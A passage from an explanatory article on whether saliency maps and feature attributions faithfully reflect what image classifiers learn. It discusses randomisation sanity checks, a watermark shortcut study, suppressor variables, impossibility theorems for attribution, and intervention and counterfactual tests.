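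Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop passes the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at each layer, which gives crisp outlines. It failed, because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. In the label test, Guided Backprop's maps did change, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for a label the researchers had assigned at random.

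The results for Integrated Gradients, and for gradients multiplied by the input, depended on whether the maps kept their plus and minus signs. In maps without signs, the bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, but when the signs were kept, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

For example, suppose five pixels in a row have brightness values of 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and a trained network's gradients are 2, 1, 1, −1 and 2. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel gives 0, 0, 0.9, −0.8 and 0. If randomising the network changes the gradients to −1, 2, −1, 1 and 1, the products become 0, 0, −0.9, 0.8 and 0. Every nonzero score has changed sign, so the pixel that counted for the label now counts against it, and vice versa. But a heatmap that ignores signs looks the same, because the picture determines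 where the scores can be large.

The picture can show through in a map even without multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a tiny network that applies a single 3-by-3 filter across a picture. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nearby filter responses are positive. Across a plain area, the pattern of responses is the same everywhere, so the gradients are equal. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

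### Why passing or failing can mislead

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a failure may reflect the task instead of the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to. A map for a trained network should therefore highlight the digit, but a reasonable map for a random network might highlight it too.

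They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular list, which included espresso. Guided Backprop's maps for this network highlighted only the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both objects. In another, they added a shape to some pictures of digits. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for a network that had learned to classify shapes, and the digit for one that had learned to classify digits. Plain gradients did the same.

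These examples show that Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, but it still isn't a safe choice for ordinary photographs of one object, where its map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. They doubt that the test can do much more than rule out such methods, since both methods they tried passed on suitable tasks.

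The way researchers measure similarity also matters. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used is the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch. Part of it is the fraction

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the fraction. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise therefore gets close to the best possible score on the test, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks also look rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

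Several members of this team had helped to develop LRP, which scores poorly on the test. They argue that a good map should stay partly the same, because randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't use it, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after the top layers are randomised.

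Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total has only about a 3% chance of being larger, by a formula that Binder and colleagues derive. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the old ones. The LRP maps barely changed, as they should if the network was still doing much the same thing.

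*When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook from the MICCAI Educational Challenge, compares gradient maps of one chest X-ray. The correlation between the maps for a trained network and a random one was 0.04. Randomising only the final part of the trained network left a correlation of 0.34. The higher correlation doesn't mean that the gradient method got worse.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test to check whether a map responds to randomisation at all, but not to rank the methods that pass. Even passing is weak evidence that a method's maps are useful. A program could add up a network's parameters, use the total to start a random-number generator, and draw the numbers as a heatmap. Randomising the parameters would change the total and give a completely different map, so the program would pass even though its maps were worthless.

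Some researchers still conclude too much when saliency maps pass the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with its own saliency maps, which changed a lot when the researchers randomised the network's parameters. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but it is only a sign that the maps depend on the parameters, which is a much weaker claim.

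### Choosing the right comparison

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers used a standard analysis that tested many locations without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who explain neural networks make similar mistakes, and should compare each finding with a null model, a system that lacks whatever they claim to have found.

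The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random parameters. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. The classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, although this BERT had learned nothing. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, so a result like this looks impressive compared with guessing but not compared with a random network.

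Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from a completely random one. Other null models are possible, such as a network with a single random block or a copy saved partway through training, and each one tests something different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all do better than the null model and fit the network equally well.

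A random network is also the wrong comparison for someone who suspects the model has learned a shortcut. Suppose a map is bright over a watermark. To find out whether it would be less bright if the watermark had not helped predict the label, researchers need a second network of the same design, trained in the same way on pictures where the watermark has no link to the label.

### Cats, dogs and watermarks

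Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made this comparison in *Feature salience* (2026), using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three versions of the collection. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks. The team trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random starting points for each of five ways of splitting the data.

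They then took test photographs that the networks had not seen, made a copy of each with the watermark and a copy without it, and drew maps for both. They used five methods: Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients; two versions of LRP, known as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ; and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backprop. For each map they ignored the signs of the scores and calculated

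relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels got no more importance than the rest of the picture. The watermark covered about 12% of each picture, so a value of 2 means the watermark got nearly a quarter of the total importance.

The table shows the networks' AUROC on three kinds of test set and the relative importance Integrated Gradients assigned to the watermark when it was present. The lower figure is for dogs and the higher for cats.

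| Watermarks in training | AUROC, no watermarks | AUROC, half of each animal | AUROC, mostly dogs | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.923 | 1.80–1.89 |
| On half of each animal | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 1.64–1.72 |
| None | 0.898 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 2.31–2.44 |

The AUROCs in the top row show that the first group of networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.923 when most of the watermarks were on dogs, but it fell to 0.790 when the watermark no longer helped to distinguish the animals. Networks trained on images with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs performed about equally well on every collection.

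The maps hardly reflected this difference. All five methods gave the watermark extra importance for every group of networks. Its average relative importance ranged from about 1.2 to 3.2, with many averages close to 2. In the copies without a watermark, the same pixels scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the networks had learned from class-linked or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%.

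That last figure slightly understates how informative the maps are, because it covers all the test pictures, including the half with no watermark, where there was little to make the maps differ. In pictures of cats with the watermark, LRP-αβ gave the watermark a relative importance of 2.11 for networks that had learned the shortcut and 1.77 for those trained on balanced watermarks. The difference is real, but a developer with one network and one map would have nothing to compare the 2.11 with.

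The maps also failed to show that the networks used the watermark's absence. The watermark was always in the same place, so for networks that had learned to associate it with dogs, its absence was evidence for a cat. Yet in pictures without the watermark, the maps gave the place where it would have been only about average importance. A developer who looked only at the maps for those pictures would have had no reason to suspect that the networks relied on the watermark.

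Clark and colleagues also applied an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and doesn't use the network. It gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.58 for dogs and 1.79 for cats, close to the values from several attribution methods. This similarity alone doesn't prove that the results of those methods don't depend on the network, because image classifiers use edges too.

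To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, the team reversed the colour encoding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. This left the pictures and their edges unchanged. Networks trained with the reversed encoding performed almost exactly as before, and those with class-linked watermarks again relied on the shortcut: their AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.782. But for these networks, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

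The baseline helps explain the reversal. Integrated Gradients tends to give low scores to pixels close to its baseline, which here was zero. A pale watermark was far from zero when zero meant black, but close to it under the reversed code, where zero meant white. Reversing the code in effect changed the baseline, so a different map was to be expected. The difference still matters to someone looking for shortcuts, because the networks relied on the watermark under both codes, but three of the five methods highlighted it under only one.

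A further experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a watermark. The networks had to tell animals from vehicles, and in one version of the training data half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were lighter. Networks trained on this version scored 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Four of the methods gave lightness more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not the networks had learned this shortcut. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only for networks that had learned to use it, as a developer would want.

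### Could a bright watermark be a faithful result?

Clark and colleagues show convincingly that, in these experiments, a watermark's brightness in the saliency map was a poor guide to whether the watermark had predicted the label in training. They also conclude that the maps depend mostly on how the test picture looks and are "largely independent of the actual model". This doesn't follow directly from the first result, because a watermark can affect a network's output even if it didn't predict the label in training.

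The bottom row of the table suggests that the watermark affected the output even of networks that had never seen one in training. Their AUROC was 0.898 without watermarks, 0.871 when half the pictures of each animal had one, and 0.847 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Half of all the pictures had a watermark in both of the last two collections, so the extra drop suggests that the watermark tended to push the output towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark for these networks may therefore be right about what affected the output. The maps also gave the watermark more importance for these networks than for any others, so the maps depended on training. Among networks trained with balanced watermarks or none, the difference in training explained 10% to 33% of the variation.

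The maps are harder to defend for networks trained on balanced watermarks. The watermark barely changed these networks' AUROC, but all five methods still gave it extra importance. It could have been a suppressor, if the networks used its pixels to work out what the animal underneath looked like. Erasing part of the watermark might then change the output even though adding all of it did not. The networks may instead have ignored the watermark, in which case the maps were wrong.

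AUROC can't settle the question, because it measures how well a network ranks a whole collection. The missing measurement is the change in a network's output for each photograph:

effect of the watermark = f(photograph with watermark) − f(photograph without watermark)

Researchers would need to make the same calculation for a control, such as a scrambled watermark with similar brightness and as many edges. They could then compare these effects with the maps. If the maps are faithful for all three groups of networks, the watermark should get high importance in pictures where it changed the output a lot and low importance where it changed the output little. If the maps mainly reflect what stands out in a picture, the watermark should get about twice the average importance even where it had almost no effect.

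Clark and colleagues don't report this measurement, although they ran every network on both copies of each photograph and so had the outputs to calculate the watermark's effect. They could also have calculated it from their Integrated Gradients maps. Because of completeness, the total of the signed scores for one copy minus the total for the other, with the same baseline, is exactly the watermark's effect on the output. But they dropped the signs and divided by the picture's average, which removed this information. If half of the watermark's pixels score +3 and the other half −3, they contribute nothing overall, but without signs they look very important.

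The paper therefore does not establish how often the maps were unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one standard type of network, used each method's default settings, and did not control the information in the cats and dogs themselves. They also say they can't completely rule out some influence from what the networks had learned.

The MICCAI Educational Challenge notebook includes the missing measurement for one picture. Its network was trained on X-rays with a small bright square in one corner if they showed pneumonia and in the opposite corner if they showed normal lungs. Painting both corners grey in one pneumonia X-ray lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.00 to 0.40. Across the test set, accuracy was 100% with the squares and 67% without them. The square covered 1.6% of the image and received 57% of the importance from Integrated Gradients, but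 only 2% from Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid can miss small objects. A bright square might stand out in a map even if the network ignored it, so the fall in probability is much better evidence than the 57% that the network used the square. Also testing a control patch, like the random ones that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays, would strengthen that evidence.

### What remains of the horse-tag story

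Clark and colleagues present their experiment as a test of the story about the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. The main finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. The stronger claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that an explanation can sometimes expose such a fault "from a single test image", doesn't hold up. A bright tag in one map is a reason to test the classifier on edited pictures, but it doesn't by itself show that the classifier had learned to associate the tag with horses.

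The original study also contains evidence that maps don't just highlight whatever stands out. The neural network did not rely on the tag, and its map left the tag dark. In pictures of boats, the Fisher vector classifier's map was bright over the water and gave negative scores to the boats, even though their outlines are much sharper. Consistent with this map, the classifier classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

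In these comparisons, the researchers used different LRP rules for each kind of classifier, so the rules may account for some of the contrast. Researchers can also easily conclude too much from them. The padding shortcut in the aeroplane pictures disproved the conclusion of an earlier paper on the same comparison, *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), that deep networks respond to the object and ignore its surroundings.

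They made a better-controlled comparison using the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. They saved 200 copies of a network during training and drew LRP maps for every copy using the same recorded frames, and they repeated this for six training runs. Because the network design, frames and attribution method stayed the same, only learning could change the maps. The ball became important first, and then the paddle. After about 50 rounds of training, the gaps at the sides of the wall also became more important, around the time the networks began to dig tunnels there to get the ball behind the bricks. Maps based on plain gradients showed no such change in the gaps.

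Those LRP maps clearly reflected something the networks had learned, even though a gap in a wall is not especially eye-catching. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not fill in the gaps to see whether the networks would choose different moves, so the faithfulness of those maps is still untested. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the horse tag by training identical networks on pictures with class-linked tags, balanced tags or no tags, and drawing the maps with one set of LRP rules. Pasting the tag into each test picture would then show whether the maps were brightest where the tag changed the output most.

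## What a highlighted feature contributes to the decision

Suppose researchers ran the horse-tag experiment and found that the maps were brightest wherever the tag changed the output most. Those maps would be faithful, and they would show a developer that the tag mattered. They would not show whether the network responded to the tag's letters or to any pale rectangle, or whether the tag was enough by itself or mattered only when the picture also contained grass.

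*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still add nothing to what the prediction already reveals. One of its examples is the gradient of a model whose output forms flat steps. The gradient on each step is zero, which is correct but doesn't help anyone understand the output.

### A bright region contains many things

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% chance of being malignant and displays a heatmap. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist can't say, because the map shows where the software found its evidence but not what the evidence was.

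The same pixels of a lung carry the texture of the tissue, the shape of its outline, its density and perhaps part of a tube. An attribution method scores the pixels and not these properties. Two tiny models of neighbouring pixels, p and q, show how much this can hide:

density model = p + q

edge model = p − q

The density model responds to the overall brightness of two neighbouring pixels, p and q, and the edge model responds to the difference between them. If p is 1 and q is 0, both models output 1. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give p a score of 1 and q a score of 0 for both models. These scores don't show that raising q to 1 would double the density model's output and reduce the edge model's to 0. Signed gradients would distinguish the models, because they are (1, 1) for the density model and (1, −1) for the edge model. But in a real X-ray,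 a person would have to recognise a texture detector from some 50,000 signed gradients.

A map can show that a model has a fault without showing what the fault is. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post on healthcare AI, describes a classifier for a type of brain cancer. A tool called ReX searched each scan for a part that was sufficient to produce the classifier's answer. In one scan this was roughly the tumour, but in another it was the eyeball. The classifier might have responded to the eye itself or to the slice's height in the head. Developers often remove eyes and skulls from brain scans before training. That would stop the classifier from using the eye, but the outline of the brain might still reveal the slice's height.

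### The same scores can come from different rules

Ankolekar also notes that a ranking of variables doesn't show how they interacted. For example, two alarms for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might both check for fever and low blood pressure. The AND alarm needs both signs, while the OR alarm needs only one. A third system outputs the average of the two signs.

| Rule | Output with both signs | With one sign | With neither | Shapley values |
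|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| Average | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley values compare a patient who has both signs with one who has neither. Under AND, the sign added first contributes 0 and the sign added second contributes 1. Under OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each sign comes first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is ½ under both rules.

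Suppose a nurse finds that the blood pressure cuff was loose and the patient's pressure is normal. The AND alarm should stop and the OR alarm should continue, but a doctor who had seen only the scores could not have predicted either. Occlusion distinguishes the two alarms, because removing one sign lowers the AND output by 1 and leaves the OR output unchanged. However, it gives both signs a score of 0 under OR, which wrongly suggests that neither contributed to the alarm.

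A heatmap that is equally bright over both lungs has the same ambiguity. The model may need cloudiness in both lungs, or cloudiness in either lung may be enough.

### A model can use a feature that says nothing about the label

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two measurements, a and b. The signal is either 1 or −1, and the label is the signal:

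a = signal + noise

b = noise

best model = a − b = signal

By itself, b is useless for predicting the label. The best model still gives it a weight of −1, as large as the weight of a, because subtracting b removes the noise from a. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, then a is 3, b is 2, and the model's output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values are both 3 for a and −2 for b, so the suppressor's score is twice the size of the output.

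Ignoring all but the highest-scoring features would not solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues also consider noise in a that is only correlated with b. The best weight for b, relative to the weight for a, is then

−c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ measure how widely the noise varies in a and b. If c is 0.8 and the noise varies three times as widely in a, the weight for b is −2.4. The uninformative measurement looks more than twice as important as the informative one.

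Haufe and colleagues argue that b should get a score of zero, because most uses of attributions assume that an important feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and propose it as a minimum requirement. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, LRP and SHAP all violate it. Deletion tests of faithfulness don't detect the violation, because deleting b makes the model's predictions worse.

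The Pattern method meets the requirement in this example. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Here the output equals the signal, so a gets 1 and b gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to more complicated models.

The distinction matters when a developer decides what to repair. Clark and colleagues contrast suppression with confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both a feature and the label. Their example of a confounder is the source tag in the horse pictures, and a model that relies on it may fail on pictures from other sources. But a watermark that covers part of an animal and has no link to the label may be a suppressor. A faithful map can highlight both, but a developer who stopped the model from using the suppressor could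 make the model worse.

The formula a − b from the noise example could also describe someone's savings, with a as income and b as spending. Income and spending may vary independently, and spending carries real information about savings. The weights are the same in both examples, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the model alone, and any method that looks only at the weights must give b the same score in both.

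### Should the suppressor's score be zero?

One reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use b. If the instrument that records b failed and sent 0, the output in the example would jump from 1 to 3. An engineer who had been told that b was unimportant might not think to check the instrument.

Requiring every important feature to have its own link to the label also excludes some features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Either coin alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A method that met the requirement would assign both coins zero importance. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept the general point that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

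*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a related example with three on/off inputs. The label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and a hidden, fair coin flip decides whether those two are the first and second or the first and third. A model that uses only the first and second inputs is right 75% of the time, as is a model that uses only the first and third, and no model can do better without the result of the coin flip. Each input on its own is unrelated to the label, so a measure of each input's association with the label would be zero for all three and couldn't show which of the two models was in use.

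Martin and Haufe try to keep combinations of features without crediting suppressors. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

Suppose the reading is 135. With the other figures in the example, including a diabetes rate of 15%, the probability of diabetes is about 66% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrates and less than 0.1% if the patient ate 110 grams. The larger breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. A reader of the chart might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

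Their method, cc-Shapley, instead measures what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone set the glucose reading to 135 regardless of the patient. Breakfast would then reveal nothing, so it gets a score of zero. To calculate this, researchers need to know that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which they can't establish from the data alone. A doctor can supply that knowledge for a blood test, but drawing a causal diagram for the pixels of an X-ray is much harder. The formula also measures a feature's importance for diabetes itself rather than for a model's prediction, so two models that used breakfast differently would get the same scores.

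*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper on this problem, separated a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the label. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between similar aims should depend on the application. They tested this argument on the two kinds of Shapley values described earlier.

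In one test, researchers trained a model to predict which borrowers would fail to repay a loan, then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values, which credit only features the model uses, than when they were ranked by conditional Shapley values. In another test, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they shared credit among correlated genes instead of favouring the few that the model happened to use.

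Haufe and colleagues want a suppressor to score zero, but conditional values don't guarantee this. In the example with a = 3 and b = 2, if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the conditional values are about 0.82 for a and 0.18 for b, the suppressor. That score is smaller and has changed sign, but it isn't zero.

The score of −2 for b correctly describes the formula a − b, but it is a mistake to read it as information about the label. Haufe and colleagues are therefore right that an attribution can't support a discovery or a treatment by itself. However, a general rule that suppressors get zero would hide the model's dependence on those features from the people who maintain it.

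### Scores do not settle "what if"

A rejected borrower may want to know whether a smaller loan would be approved, and a doctor may want to know whether a patient's predicted risk would fall with a lower laboratory value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that many attribution methods can't guarantee a better answer to such questions than a guess. The theorem has three main assumptions:

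- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The set of possible models is rich. Models that behave in opposite ways near the input can behave differently enough elsewhere to end up with the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

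Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The baseline must also lie outside the range of small changes the user is asking about.

Suppose a user looks at the scores and then answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output would rise if a feature rose slightly. Let sensitivity be the user's lowest chance of correctly answering yes, over all the models for which yes is right. Let specificity be the lowest chance of correctly answering no, over all the models for which no is right. The theorem states that

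sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution score and still respond in opposite directions when its value changes. For example, two models might each use a single laboratory value and output 0 at a baseline value of 0. For a patient whose value is 5, both output 10. The first model's output rises steadily by 2 per unit, while the second's rises to 14 at a value of 4 and then falls to 10 at 5. Completeness requires a score of 10 for both. But if the patient's value fell to 4, the first model's output would drop to 8 and the second's would rise to 14. Any fixed rule for predicting the direction of change from the score is therefore wrong about one of the models. Guessing at random doesn't solve this, because raising the chance of being right about one model lowers it for the other. With more features, linearity allows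 the same construction for each one.

A feature can score high even when the model is insensitive to small changes in it, because the output may have levelled off before the path from the baseline reached the patient's values. A feature the model uses can also score zero, because the output may have risen and fallen back along that path.

The theorem shows that attribution methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee across all possible models that their scores will reveal the model's behaviour near the input. The Integrated Gradients score of 10 is still a correct account of the total change from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is too broad because Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

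It also concerns the worst case, so the scores could still be informative about the networks that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real networks and again found results close to random guessing. Someone who knows more about the model can do better. For instance, a hospital that knows the output always rises with the laboratory value can rule out the second model in the example.

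The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. At a value of 5, the gradients for the two models are 2 and −4, which give the correct direction for a small enough change. A more direct solution is to enter 4 and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know, then query the model repeatedly. A limited number of queries can still miss a narrow spike between the tested values, so users have to assume that the output doesn't change too abruptly.

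Even a perfect answer to such a query describes only the model. In the noise example, entering a new value for b changes the output. But if the noise changed in the world, a and b would change together and the output would stay the same. Neither change would affect the label. Haufe and colleagues similarly point out that treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without curing the disease.

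### Experiments that could prove an explanation wrong

An intervention test can show which of the things in a bright region affects the model's output. In the lung example, researchers could blur the region, which removes fine texture but mostly preserves average density. They could darken it, which changes the density but keeps the outlines, or paint over the tube and leave the tissue alone. Each edit needs a control, such as the same blur on another part of the X-ray. Swapping the side markers in the COVID-19 study was such a test, with random patches as the control.

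The result is direct evidence about the model's behaviour, but it depends on the quality of the edit. If painting over a tube leaves a smudge, the smudge may change the output. Researchers must also think of the right property to edit, since an X-ray may differ from a normal one in ways that nobody has named.

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose making such tests a routine part of explaining a model. They regard a heatmap as a measurement, like a microscope image, and define an explanation as a hypothesis in words that predicts what the model will do with new inputs. It should be possible to prove the hypothesis wrong, and changing its details should spoil its predictions.

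Researchers studied a model that estimates risk from microscope slides of colorectal cancer. Based on earlier analyses of the model, they wrote down an explanation that included the claims that aggressive tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then slid a small window across a slide so that it gradually took in a new kind of tissue, and watched how the score changed.

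- When the window took in healthy glands, the score rose, although the explanation predicted a fall. The researchers often found very high scores for glands.
- When it took in immune cells next to a tumour, the score also rose instead of falling. In many other places, regions with immune cells did get low scores.
- When it took in fat cells mixed with tumour cells, the score rose as predicted, and this result was highly consistent.

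So two of the three claims failed at the places tested. The sliding window is better than painted edits in that it uses real tissue. But as new tissue enters on one side, other tissue leaves on the opposite side. Schirris and colleagues don't report control moves that brought in nothing of interest, so the change in score may partly reflect the tissue that left.

They also measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, described each of 132 patches in words, then used the description and an explanation to guess whether the risk score was high or low. The table shows the AUROC of these guesses.

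| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation did little better than guessing, and reversing a reasonable explanation reversed the result, so GPT-4o was following its instructions. But the detailed explanation did hardly better than a single sentence about tumour and immune cells. This comparison can be used to rule out a bad explanation, but it couldn't distinguish two plausible ones. A low score may also mean that GPT-4o misdescribed the tissue. The researchers tested only one model, on patches they chose by hand from 15 slides.

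### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of an input for which the model gives a different answer. Unlike a heatmap, it can show which property of the image may matter, and the viewer doesn't have to guess in advance which property to edit. For example, if an altered X-ray has clearer lungs, cloudiness may matter. The generator in the COVID-19 study made such images, but it changed the lungs and the side markers together, so the researchers still had to test the markers separately.

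Some methods look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, but Wilming and colleagues show that this change can include a suppressor. In the example with a = 3 and b = 2, the output is 1 and the answer changes at 0. The nearest point with an output of 0 has both measurements at 2.5, so the method lowers a and raises b by the same amount. A person might wrongly conclude that b is related to the label. Counterfactual images also depend on the program that draws them. If the program can't draw a convincing chest tube, the images won't show that the model relies on one.

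### Scores for combinations

For two on/off features that are both on, a simple interaction score is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This gives 1 for the AND alarm, −1 for the OR alarm and 0 for the average, so it separates three rules that had the same Shapley values. For the infection model from earlier, it gives 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2, which is the number of points the model adds for having both symptoms. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, a framework that searches for interactions like these and scores them.

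The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. An X-ray divided into 64 patches has 2,016 pairs of patches, while one with 50,176 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, and a rule may involve three or more features. The score still depends on the baseline. A score showing that a patch over the heart interacts with one over the lung also doesn't reveal what the model detected in either.

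### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal computation instead of only its inputs and outputs. They might ask whether a chest X-ray classifier has an internal signal for tubes, which layers produce it, and how later layers combine it with signs of a collapsed lung. The answers could show what the classifier detects in a highlighted region and how it uses that information to reach a decision, which a heatmap doesn't show.

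Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activity of one layer whether, for example, an X-ray contains a tube. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that information about tubes is present in the layer, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers can remove or change the internal signal and see whether the output changes. This test also needs a control, such as removing a random signal of similar strength.

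Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns, which people then try to name. Barez and colleagues list several problems: some patterns never become active, others duplicate each other or split one idea into several, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different patterns. A name such as "chest tube" is therefore a hypothesis to test on new images. People can also become overconfident after understanding only part of a network.

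All of this requires access to the network's parameters, which a hospital that buys a commercial system may not have. Even a complete account of the computation would not show whether a feature is a suppressor. Someone who can follow every step of a − b still needs data about the label, and often causal knowledge, to find out whether b is noise or spending.

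## Whether the accuracy of a map can be measured

A developer choosing between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients would want to know which draws more accurate maps. People can measure a classifier's accuracy by counting its mistakes on test pictures they have labelled. Maps can't be checked this way because nobody has labelled the pixels that a network relied on, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues noted in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

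People can know exactly how a model works and still disagree about whether a map of it is accurate. The infection model was fully known, yet the methods scored its two symptoms differently because they measured different things. Anyone testing a map's accuracy therefore has to decide first what the map should measure. Most tests compare how much the output changes when the highest-scoring features are changed with how much it changes when other features are.

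*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence a model's prediction. Some researchers build artificial images in which the two should be the same. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The background does not help predict the shape, so the test counts any importance a map assigns to it as an error.

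This assumption is reasonable, but it can fail. A network may need the background visible inside an empty circle to tell it from a filled one. Other parts of the background could be suppressors. A method that does well on drawn shapes may still do badly on X-rays, so researchers have looked for tests that work with real pictures and ordinary networks.

### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

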